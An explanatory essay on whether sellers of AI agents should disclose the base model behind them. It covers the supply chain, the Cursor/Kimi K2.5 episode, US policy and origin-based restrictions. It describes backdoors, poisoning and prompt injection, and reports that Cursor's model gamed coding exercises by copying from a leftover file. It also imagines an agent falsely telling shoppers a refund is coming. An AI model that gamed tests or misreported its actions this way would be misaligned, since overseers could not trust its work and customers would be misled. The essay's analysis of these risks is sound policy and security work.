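# Disclosing the base model behind an AI agent, and the risk of hidden behaviour in it

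## How an agent is built on another company's model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or send messages. Many companies that sell agents build them on a base model, which is a language model trained by another organisation. The buyer often sees only the seller's brand. Companies, lawmakers and security researchers disagree about what the seller should reveal about the base model. They disagree most about behaviour that the model may have picked up in training and that nobody has told the buyer about.

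In an invented example, a furniture retailer wants an agent that answers shoppers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds. Four organisations help supply it.

The upstream developer trains the base model on a very large body of text. Training adjusts the numbers in a network, called weights, until the network predicts the next token well. A token is a snippet of text, typically about four characters long. In this case, the upstream developer then publishes the weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify, and adds that developers rarely share the training data and code as well. Anyone who downloads the model therefore gets billions of numbers, but usually no record of the text used to train them.

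A contractor does the post-training, which is further training that adapts a base model to a particular use. The contractor may fine-tune the model on example conversations, or use reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Here the contractor works from old customer-service conversations.

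The host is the company whose computers run the model when shoppers use the agent. It can be the upstream developer, a cloud company or a smaller firm that sells through a marketplace. Hindustan Times' *The rise of the AI marketplace* describes OpenRouter, the best known of these marketplaces, where customers switch between models and pay a small fee on top. In *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, says about 77% of requests there go to models that several hosts offer. By default, the platform picks the host for each request based on price, waiting time and the cost of retries, so two messages from the same shopper may run on different companies' computers.

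The agent builder writes the software that links the model to the retailer's order database, refund system and email, then sells the finished agent to the retailer.

One company can fill more than one role. An upstream developer that keeps its weights private usually also hosts the model, or licenses a cloud company to do so. The chain can also include intermediate models. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba, into a system called Snowdon, and then based its in-house model, Thomson-1, on Snowdon. The legal technology firm Harvey post-trained its Harvey Tenet on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Both firms named the base model, but the maker of the coding tool Cursor at first did not.

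A model's provenance is the record of which earlier models its weights came from, what steps produced them, and who carried out those steps. A product's nationality is a poor guide to its provenance. The National Law Review cites two national projects built on Qwen, K2 Think from the United Arab Emirates and SEA-LION from Singapore.

### Three separate risks

A buyer who worries about an unknown model may have any of three things in mind, and they call for different remedies.

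Customer data reaches whoever runs the model. When a shopper writes in, the agent builder's software sends the host the message along with whatever the answer requires, such as a name, an address and an order history. Walker explains that agents resend the same long context at every step of a task, so the host receives this data repeatedly. What happens to the data depends on the host's policies and the law that applies to the host. The model's origin does not determine this, since hosts headquartered in the United States served 44% of OpenRouter's tokens on Chinese-built models in late September 2026. Many hosts also offer zero data retention, a promise to keep no copy of the text afterwards, but their computers still process every word.

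Malicious code inside the model file is a different problem. Some file formats, such as pickle, which has long been common among Python programmers, can hold program instructions next to the weights. A computer that opens such a file may run those instructions before anyone uses the model. This is an ordinary software attack, and engineers can defend against it in the usual ways, such as requiring a format like safetensors, which stores the weights as plain data, and opening unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, counts attacks that depend on executable code separately from those that depend on the agent following instructions in text, even when both arrive in the same package.

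The remaining risk is behaviour stored in the model's numerical weights. Training may leave a model with a tendency to produce certain outputs in certain circumstances. This tendency comes from the combined effect of a great many weights, not from any line of code, so a virus scanner cannot detect it. Converting the file to a safer format does not remove the behaviour, because the weights are preserved.

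Local hosting means that the agent builder or the retailer runs the model on its own computers, so customer records are no longer routinely sent to an outside host. It does not remove malicious code in the model file, which the company now opens on its own machines. It also does not change behaviour that comes from the weights, which are the same wherever the model runs.

That behaviour can also bring back the data problem. Although weights cannot open a network connection, the software around them can if the agent has a tool for sending email or fetching web pages. A model that tends to misuse such a tool could send customer records out of the retailer's own machine without authorisation, which security specialists call exfiltration.

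### Planted and unintended behaviour

Hidden behaviour is behaviour that a model learned in training, that nobody tells the user about, and that ordinary testing does not reveal. Tests can miss it simply because it is rare. If one conversation in ten thousand triggers it, a test of a thousand typical conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Some hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which someone plants deliberately and which appears only under a chosen condition. This condition, called the trigger, may be a word, a date or a kind of task. Someone at the upstream developer or the contractor, or an outsider who placed examples in the training text, could have taught the retailer's model to approve any refund when a message contains a particular phrase. The damage may come months after the planting, and at a different company. Truong-Le and colleagues describe this gap between insertion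 and activation as a recurring feature of attacks on agents, and they treat backdoors as one of eight classes. Experiments are needed to determine whether a backdoor in the base model survives the contractor's post-training.

Other hidden behaviour is accidental. Suppose employees in the old conversations pasted a customer's whole order history, including addresses, into their replies. A model trained on those conversations may learn to do the same, and sometimes paste the wrong customer's record. If the contractor's scoring favoured conversations that ended quickly, the model may also learn to say a refund is on its way when it isn't, because shoppers then stop asking.

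A planted backdoor and an unintended tendency may harm the shopper in the same way, but the difference matters for detection and blame. Whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, whereas nobody hides an unintended tendency, and it will appear at some rate in ordinary use. A supplier that answers "none known" on a questionnaire is lying if it planted the behaviour, but may be honest if the fault is accidental. A retailer that discovers a strange refund will often be unable to tell which of the two caused it.

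### From a wrong answer to an action

A language model by itself produces only text. In an agent, the builder's software gives the model a description of the available tools and the format for requesting them. When the output contains a request in that format, such as the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again for the next step. Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish agents from standalone language models by these side effects outside the model.

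Hidden behaviour in a base model can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can act before anyone checks its output. A faulty chatbot might wrongly tell a shopper that she is owed $400, but an employee could notice the error before paying. An agent with the same fault and the ability to make payments could send the money itself. If it can also send email, it could send a reply containing another customer's address before anyone at the company reads it.

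The same arrangement gives the agent builder a defence that does not depend on the weights. Its software can refuse refunds above a fixed sum, block messages to unknown addresses or hold a request until a person approves it. These controls limit the damage from both planted and accidental behaviour, though the evidence for them is patchy. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 explicit pairings of an attack with a safeguard in the literature, but the original sources had directly assessed only 278 of them, and strong protection was uncommon.

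Their review also found that the largest group of attacks works through tools and tool interfaces. The group that most papers cover is prompt injection, in which hostile instructions sit in an email or web page that the agent reads. Neither kind of attack needs a backdoor hidden in the model, and both can succeed against a model of any origin.

### How widely companies rely on open-weight models

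Nobody has a full count of the products built on another company's open-weight model. Anyone with enough computing power can run one, so no central source of data exists, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. The figures for 2026 come from marketplaces, payment records and download sites, and each measures something narrower than how many products rely on these models.

Most of the striking figures are based on tokens, the units of text that models process. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled about 60% of weekly tokens in late September 2026 but accounted for only 26% of spending, according to Walker. Models from Chinese developers handled about two thirds of those open-weight tokens, or roughly 40% of all tokens on the platform. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) counts requests instead and reports that Chinese models received 48% of them for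 5–11 October, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined.

Later counts of Chinese models' share are higher. Six Chinese models alone processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A tracker cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* put the share of all Chinese developers at 73% in its latest week as of 3 December. Keys labelled as agentic accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's token volume in October, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026).

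Vercel, a company that helps developers build and run applications, operates a similar gateway and publishes monthly figures. Open-weight models processed 36% of its tokens in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and 56% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, gives a figure of 71% for September. Open-weight models' share of spending rose from 8.6% to 14% to about 23% over the same three months. Vercel's July figures count only four developers as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so they leave out Qwen and every Western open-weight model.

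Price explains much of the gap between volume and spending. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that DeepSeek's business service costs 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Open-weight models have a much smaller share when measured by customers than by tokens, since a few heavy users can shift a token total. In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), while such models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found that 6.1% of those that spend on AI paid for a model-serving platform in July, up from 4.5% in January. Nolan, who reports that figure, puts Anthropic at 43.5% of the business market in the same data and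 OpenAI at 39.7%. Among consumers, American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Lowy Institute analysis reported by UA.News.

The National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 the Qwen family had passed one billion downloads and was the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models. Some of those downloads may be experiments, and many of the derivatives may never reach a product.

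The furniture retailer would barely appear in any of this data. It pays the agent builder, so payment records show an ordinary software purchase, and if the agent builder hosts the model itself, no marketplace handles the traffic. The customer counts therefore probably understate how many businesses depend on an open-weight model, and the businesses they miss include those least likely to know that they depend on one.

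### Four positions on disclosure

Supporters of public disclosure want agent builders to name the base model publicly, for instance in a bill of materials (a structured list of a product's components), so that customers and researchers can tell which products contain a faulty model. Supporters of restriction by origin would bar models from certain countries from some or all uses. They argue that a hostile government could influence the model's developer and that no inspection can rule out a backdoor. Those who put testing first would judge the model by how it behaves in the agent, regardless of who trained it or where. Others would leave disclosure to buyer and seller, since they think a business customer who cares about the base model can ask for its name and write the answer into the contract.

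## The case for telling the public which base model is used

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, made by the American company Anysphere, which is usually called Cursor too. In March 2026 the editor had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 enterprise customers, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). On 19 March the company released Composer 2, which it presented as its own model. In the launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor credited the model's gains to a first run of continued pretraining, which means training a model on more text after its main training. The company did not mention there that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in China.

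Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn ran the editor's internet traffic through a monitoring program and found the model's internal label in an outgoing request, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The label contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", which reads as Kimi K2.5 plus reinforcement learning. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection on its previous model and soon blocked it again, so customers learned the supplier's name only because of a lapse.

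The company then confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* (2026) quotes Aman Sanger, a co-founder, calling it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promising to fix that for the next model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

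Accounts of the episode differ on some points. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) dates the launch post to 19 March, and Benzinga's *Cursor Faces Backlash After Revealing Its Coding Model Was Built On Moonshot*, relying on another outlet, says the controversy began that day. Willison (2026), who reproduces Moonshot's reply, dates it 20 March, while the French article *Cursor admet que son nouvel agent de codage Composer 2* gives 21 March. Time zones may explain the gap. The Decoder credits the discovery to Moonshot's employees rather than to Fynn. It also reports Robinson's figure of a quarter as a share of pretraining, while most other outlets report it as a share of total compute. The admission came within two days of the launch, since The Decoder reported it on 21 March, and VentureBeat writes that Robinson confirmed the Kimi base within hours.

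If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used roughly three times as much computing power on the model as Moonshot had. But further training adjusts the existing weights, so this does not mean that three quarters of the model's behaviour came from Cursor.

Cursor has since named the base model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on the company's site, Rush identified Kimi K2.5 as the starting point and thanked the team behind it. Cursor said in the launch post for its next model, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, that it had used the same Moonshot checkpoint (saved set of weights).

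The admission did no obvious harm to Cursor's business. The Decoder reported talks just before the admission at a valuation of roughly $50 billion. In April SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. But Cursor was growing fast and had a popular product, so its experience is a poor guide to what a smaller seller would lose.

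Cursor's reasons for not disclosing its base model at first are a matter of inference. VentureBeat points to Cursor's valuation, which rested on its being a research company, and to the sensitivity of using a Chinese supplier. The Decoder thinks the company did not want to admit that it could not build a frontier model by itself. If either guess is right, sellers have a motive to stay silent in exactly the cases where many buyers would want to know the base model, and voluntary disclosure will miss those cases.

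### What supporters of disclosure argue

Supporters of public disclosure object first that people can't see which base models are in use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. It also found that much of this use is "hard to track", because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without mentioning its origin. A business customer can at least ask its seller, but the shopper who writes to the furniture retailer's agent has no contract with the agent builder, the host or the upstream developer, and would not know whom to ask.

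The second argument for disclosure is that a fault in a base model may carry over to every product built on it. Suppose the retailer uses agents from five sellers, and researchers discover that a popular base model sometimes sends one customer's address to another customer. If the sellers have publicly disclosed which base models they use, an employee can find the affected agents in an afternoon. Otherwise the retailer has to write to all five sellers, some of which have to ask their own suppliers, while the agents keep answering shoppers. Public disclosure also lets the researchers warn the affected companies directly.

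Companies faced a similar problem with ordinary software in December 2021, when Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a small logging component that a great many products contained, was made public. They struggled to work out which of their systems had it. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, draws on that experience to argue for bills of materials for AI, which buyers would request from sellers and consult during an incident. The parallel is imperfect because a software component is normally identical in every product that includes it, whereas agent builders change a base model's weights in post-training, which may remove a fault or leave it in place. A list of base models would show the retailer which agents to check, but the retailer would still have to check them.

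The likelihood of such faults is disputed. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites research by Anthropic and a British government institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents put a backdoor into a model with 13 billion parameters. He also cites the security firm Protect AI, which by April 2025 had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The first result concerns behaviour stored in weights, but it shows that an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried one out on a commercial model. The file count is better evidence of unsafe code in downloads than of anything a model learned in training.

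Knowing the base model's name also lets a buyer look up how it performed in tests. Fedasiuk reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for comparable American models. A company can act on that result only if it knows its agent runs on R1. Buyers also need the name to get legal advice about the supplier. The Commerce Department has put the Chinese developer Zhipu on its Entity List, a register of organisations subject to special export restrictions, and the National Law Review warns companies with exposure to US export controls that dealing with a Chinese model can itself create a risk of violation.

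The last argument for disclosure is that it would burden developers less than a ban. Fedasiuk considers a general ban on Chinese models and rejects it as unenforceable and harmful to American developers. Dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and intermediaries can pass requests on to them. A ban broad enough to work would also catch thousands of derivative models from developers with no connection to China's security services. Under a disclosure rule, those products could stay on sale. For a builder that uses one model and knows its name, compliance could take as little as a line on a web page. It would take more work if the builder switches models between tasks, or if its supplier has not told it which base model is used.

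### What exactly Fedasiuk would disclose

Fedasiuk argues in his essay that, as a general principle, American customers should be able to know where base models were trained and where their data goes, where it matters for an industry or a use. These are two separate facts, though supporters of disclosure often speak of "transparency" without distinguishing them.

His detailed example covers only the second. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could require AI service providers to disclose where they process and store user data and where others can access it from. He compares this to nutrition labels on food. Such a rule would expose a start-up that sends its customers' code to DeepSeek's servers in China, which is the practice he has in mind, but Cursor could have complied for Composer 2 by truthfully giving the location of its host's computers,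 without mentioning Moonshot.

He does propose elsewhere that the Commerce Department treat model repositories such as Hugging Face as part of the technology supply chain and impose binding security requirements on them, including documentation of provenance and automatic scanning for known signs of poisoning. Those requirements would apply to the repository where the agent builder found the model, and the retailer would see the documentation only if the builder passed it on.

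Even the general principle covers only where a model was trained, not which model it is. For Composer 2, the answer would have been that Moonshot trained it first and Cursor then did a larger amount of training. The retailer in the example above needs to know whether a particular faulty model is inside a particular agent, which a country name could not tell them.

Fedasiuk acknowledges that a label would do little by itself. He expects most price-sensitive users and start-ups to read it and keep using the model, and an American rule would not cover foreign users. He writes that transparency "will catch the negligent, not the indifferent". He therefore pairs the label with minimum safety standards for models that American cloud companies distribute and a stricter rule for federal contractors.

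John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, supports disclosure on somewhat different grounds. In November 2026 he called it "an important step in managing the potential risks" of Chinese open-weight models, and added that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. A label about data location would not address those risks, so his reasoning seems to support naming the model. He does not think disclosure is enough. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that he and his fellow chairman also want Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk infrastructure.

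### The American plan of November 2026

Moolenaar was responding to news that the Trump administration might make US companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI models. Three people told Reuters that officials were considering the requirement, which the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed. Companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, would have to post the information on their websites. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* is datelined 18 November. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) appeared two days later and is a fuller version, with replies from Airbnb and the Chinese embassy.

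These sources said the purpose was to discourage companies from relying on Chinese models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters described it as a "name and shame" approach that fits an administration otherwise opposed to regulating AI. Airbnb responded that it runs overwhelmingly on American models, and the embassy objected to what it called the politicising of trade.

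Given this purpose, the plan only partly addresses the problem of shared faults. A company that built its agent on an American or French model would not have to post anything, although a fault in that model would spread through products in the same way. It is also unclear whether Thomson Reuters' Thomson-1 and the Emirati K2 Think, which are both derived from Qwen, would count as Chinese. The furniture retailer could not comply on its own, because it would first have to get the model's name from its agent builder. Requiring the company at the end of the supply chain to disclose the model therefore works only if everyone further up must also pass on the name.

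The plan may never be adopted. Reuters could not establish whether it was gaining support within the administration or whether officials would turn it into a formal rule, and no draft appears to have followed by early December. The House committees' report, published on 20 November, grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running", which suggests some interest in Congress. But the Republicans who signed it will lose their chairmanships in January because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a Democratic Party that is eager to investigate AI companies but whose legislative plans are still unclear.

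### When a supplier disappears

Much of the American debate about where base models come from focuses on China. Events in June 2026 gave buyers outside the United States a reason to ask about American models too.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. According to the National Law Review, the order was an unpublished letter requiring the company to obtain an export licence before offering either model to any foreign person anywhere. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France had warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

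A retailer in Lisbon, for example, might have used an agent that ran on Fable 5 but carried the agent builder's brand. On 12 June, either the agent would have stopped working or the builder would have switched it to another model. After a switch, any tests the retailer had done would have covered a model the agent no longer used. If the retailer had known the original model's name, it could have read the news, asked about a replacement and tested that too. The two models had been out for only days, so few products can have depended on them, and the disruption was probably smaller than the headlines implied.

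An order against an established supplier would do more damage. In February the president directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and a court suspended parts of the action a month later. An agency that had bought an agent from a contractor needed to know at once whether it used an Anthropic model. By July the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the latest American models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

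A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever happens to the developer, but this does not guarantee access to future versions. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A buyer therefore needs to know the base model's name to judge the risk from the American or Chinese government.

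The arguments so far support telling the customer which base model is used. A line in the contract would serve the Lisbon retailer as well as a public web page, and perhaps better. The case for telling the public depends on the interests of people outside the contract, namely researchers who trace faults and shoppers whose data the agent handles.

### Whether a label only shames

Critics of disclosure can point out that, according to Reuters' unnamed sources, the American plan is meant to embarrass companies. If so, officials value the label for the suspicion it raises and not for anything readers learn from it. A guest who saw "we use Qwen" on Airbnb's website would not know which version the company runs, who hosts it, how much further training it has had or whether anyone has tested it. For a related reason, Uren (2026) calls the House report "a bit handwavy" on security in *China Is Winning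 The Open-Weight AI War*. He argues that any AI system can have flaws that are hard to detect, and that companies should plan for them wherever a model was made.

The worry about stigma has some support. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the House committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The company cited geopolitical risk, not a fault in Kimi. Public exposure may have contributed, as may SpaceX's purchase of the company, completed in August, and the larger model that Cursor was already training from scratch. Stigma can also defeat the purpose of a label, because a company that expects to be punished for naming its base model has more reason to hide the name, and outsiders may find it hard to prove the company wrong.

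Uren's point is an objection to labelling Chinese models alone, and supporters can accept it. A rule that covered every base model would require the same disclosure for an agent built on Nvidia's Nemotron as for one built on Qwen. Readers who distrust Chinese companies would still react to the name, but the law would not single out Chinese models. The label could also answer some of the questions that a name leaves open, such as how much the model was retrained and where it runs. When Reuters asked its parent company about Qwen, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson answered both in one sentence, saying that the firm had substantially retrained the model and ran it entirely within its own infrastructure.

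The name of an agent's base model becomes useful when someone finds a fault in that model or a government cuts off access to it, and by then it may be too late to start collecting names. The rest of the time, it tells most readers little, as critics say. Similarly, most shoppers ignore a food label that lists peanuts, but it matters a great deal to a few of them, and it doesn't imply that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

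Naming the base model leaves out what the agent builder added. The Batch lists the further training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed, even though Cursor had named Kimi. Cursor reported that during reinforcement learning, the model found unintended ways to pass its coding exercises. In one exercise, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program, and it recovered the name and format of a missing function from a leftover temporary file instead of working out the solution. Customers could not have learned this from a label reading "Kimi K2.5", and they know it only because Cursor chose to publish it.

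## The case for restricting models by country of origin

If Cursor had named Kimi K2.5 on launch day, its customers would still not have known whether Moonshot had planted a backdoor in the model. People who would restrict models by country of origin argue that when inspection cannot rule out a backdoor, the best remaining evidence is what the supplier stands to gain and what its government can compel it to do. On this view, a developer subject to a rival state's intelligence law should not supply models for sensitive systems, however well those models perform.

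The case for judging models by origin weakens as inspection improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry believes there is a 1% chance that developer A planted a backdoor in its model and a 0.1% chance that developer B did. It inspects both models with a method that finds one backdoor in five and never raises a false alarm, and both pass. The chance of a backdoor falls only to about 0.8% for A and 0.08% for B. The ministry still rates A's model ten times as risky, purely because of its initial beliefs about the developers. If the method found 19 backdoors in 20, passing would lower the chance for A to about 0.05%, which is below the 0.1% for B before any inspection.

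### What a government can compel

The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) made the legal argument in an April letter to Airbnb. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", and its Cybersecurity Law requires them to give the security authorities technical help on request. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that Chinese companies must report security flaws to the government before making them public. The state may therefore learn of an accidental fault in a model before foreign users do. Remler also argues that Chinese developers cannot appeal to an independent court when the government asks for data.

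The United States has already acted on this kind of reasoning. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the products of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and its software had privileged access to users' computers. Remler notes in a later Just Security essay, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, that the department considered the risk unacceptable regardless of how well the product worked.

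The parallel with Kaspersky is closest when a Chinese company hosts the model, because a host can alter or replace a model without the customer noticing. The parallel is weaker for downloaded weights, because Moonshot cannot change a copy on an American company's server. It would have had to plant any backdoor before release, without knowing who would use the model or how they would post-train it.

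Beijing also has mixed incentives for planting a backdoor. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, it wants global market share and long-term dependence on Chinese models. Researchers anywhere can examine the weights, and if they found a backdoor, it would badly damage that plan. A government might still accept the risk for a backdoor it meant to use once, in a crisis. Under Chinese law, the government could make a developer help, but this is not evidence that it has asked any developer to do so.

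### What the House inquiry asked

The joint inquiry began on 29 April 2026, when Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere. In eight requests to Airbnb, they asked which Chinese models the company used or was testing, why, and on whose computers. They also asked for every route by which customer data reached a model provider, the monthly volume of that data, internal comparisons with other models, and correspondence with Chinese developers.

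The chairmen named three severe risks in that letter: censorship, weak safeguards, and customer data passing through systems under Chinese jurisdiction. They did not list planted backdoors among these risks, but in their sixth request they asked whether anyone had independently audited the weights for backdoors, poisoning or hidden ways of sending data out. If nobody had, they asked to see any internal discussion of the decision not to do so.

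In a separate letter, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees sent Anysphere six requests. They asked about the choice of Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2, including any discussion among executives, staff and directors of whether and when to tell customers where the model came from. They asked for the results of any search for backdoors, or the reasons for not doing one. They also asked what Anysphere was doing to show customers, in real time, the identity and country of origin of every model processing their data.

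By July the tone had softened. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes "productive discussions" with both companies. On 31 July the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees wrote to DoorDash, the food delivery company. DoorDash had said publicly that its code-review system sent harder tasks to an American model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. It said this arrangement cost less than its previous one and did better on the company's own benchmark.

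The chairmen acknowledged that companies choose Chinese open-weight models for their performance, low cost and flexibility, and to avoid relying on a handful of suppliers. They accepted that a company may reduce some data risks by running a model on infrastructure it controls. For federal policy, they proposed "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" and support for American open-weight models.

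Their seven requests to DoorDash were also more precise. For each Chinese model, they wanted the exact version, any modifications, the source of the files, and the cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that a company has the file the developer published, but not what the developer put in it. The chairmen therefore also asked about tests for "trigger dependent behavior", which would include backdoors. For each kind of test DoorDash had skipped, they asked whether it had judged the test irrelevant, relied on someone else's results, accepted the risk or used another control. A company can answer that question honestly even if no adequate test exists.

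DoorDash's account of its precautions was fairly reassuring. Uren reports that the company said it treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks hashes and allows only secure file formats. The first precaution would limit the damage from a faulty model from any country.

In their November report, the chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. The chairmen think models will be harder to trace than the equipment, but they estimate that replacing a model can take months rather than years. According to Yeni Şafak, their 12 recommendations include removing Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, keeping them out of federal contract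 work, and ending the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. These measures would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests.

### Sabotage, censorship, weak safeguards and distillation

Lawmakers and commentators often combine four complaints about Chinese models, each of which needs different evidence and a different remedy.

Sabotage means that a developer, perhaps on government orders, has planted a backdoor. Of the four complaints, only this one is by definition a claim about hidden behaviour, and it has the least public evidence. Moolenaar says in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". But the chairmen cite no planted backdoor in their three letters, in which they ask whether the companies have looked for one. Remler again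 cites Huawei as a precedent, because American and allied regulators reported backdoors in its hardware and software. The November report has a classified annex, so lawmakers may have seen evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

Censorship, by contrast, is official policy in China, where rules require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". Anyone can check the effect by asking a Chinese model about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The answer matters much more to a search company or publisher than to a furniture retailer. One finding connects censorship to hidden behaviour. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was more likely to write insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Few buyers would think to test for this behaviour, which may well be an accident of training.

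A model with weak safeguards complies too readily with harmful requests or is too easily manipulated by prompt injection. Testers can measure both tendencies without knowing who made the model. The retailer needs to know whether its own agent will follow instructions in a thief's email, but its choice of model makes no difference when a criminal downloads a model to attack somebody else. The House committees point to breaches at South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule against American companies using DeepSeek would not have prevented the attacker from using the model.

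The remaining complaint is that Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. This is a hostile use of distillation, a common technique. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way since 2024. In the Anysphere letter, the chairmen cite disclosures by American developers that three of those companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

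If these allegations are true, the American developers have a serious grievance, and anyone using the Chinese models risks losing a supplier to sanctions. But copying a capability does not create a backdoor, and the chairmen acknowledge to DoorDash that unauthorised distillation would not by itself establish that a model has compromised weights. They also worry that the copies lack the originals' safeguards, but testers can check for those directly.

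Combining the complaints can make weak evidence look strong. In the Airbnb letter, the chairmen cite poor test results for DeepSeek's R1 but no tests of Qwen. They still conclude that Qwen brings "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same censorship rules apply to it. Those shared rules are good evidence that both models censor, but not that they have the same security flaws. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, writes that the lawmakers are mainly concerned about data shared with AI companies in China, a risk that depends on who hosts the model rather than where it was developed.

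### Restrictions short of a ban

In the Just Security essay, Remler considers the threat serious but argues against rushing to ban Chinese models. He writes that nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

Most of the six recommendations in Remler's June report are ways to gather and share evidence. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and the national laboratories would run classified tests. New guidelines would call for American companies that host models from adversary countries to test them and publish the results before offering them. The other recommendations are security alerts, regular meetings with allies, and a twice-yearly report on China's AI industry. He says the threat also warrants tougher measures,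 but that the government does not yet know enough to target them well.

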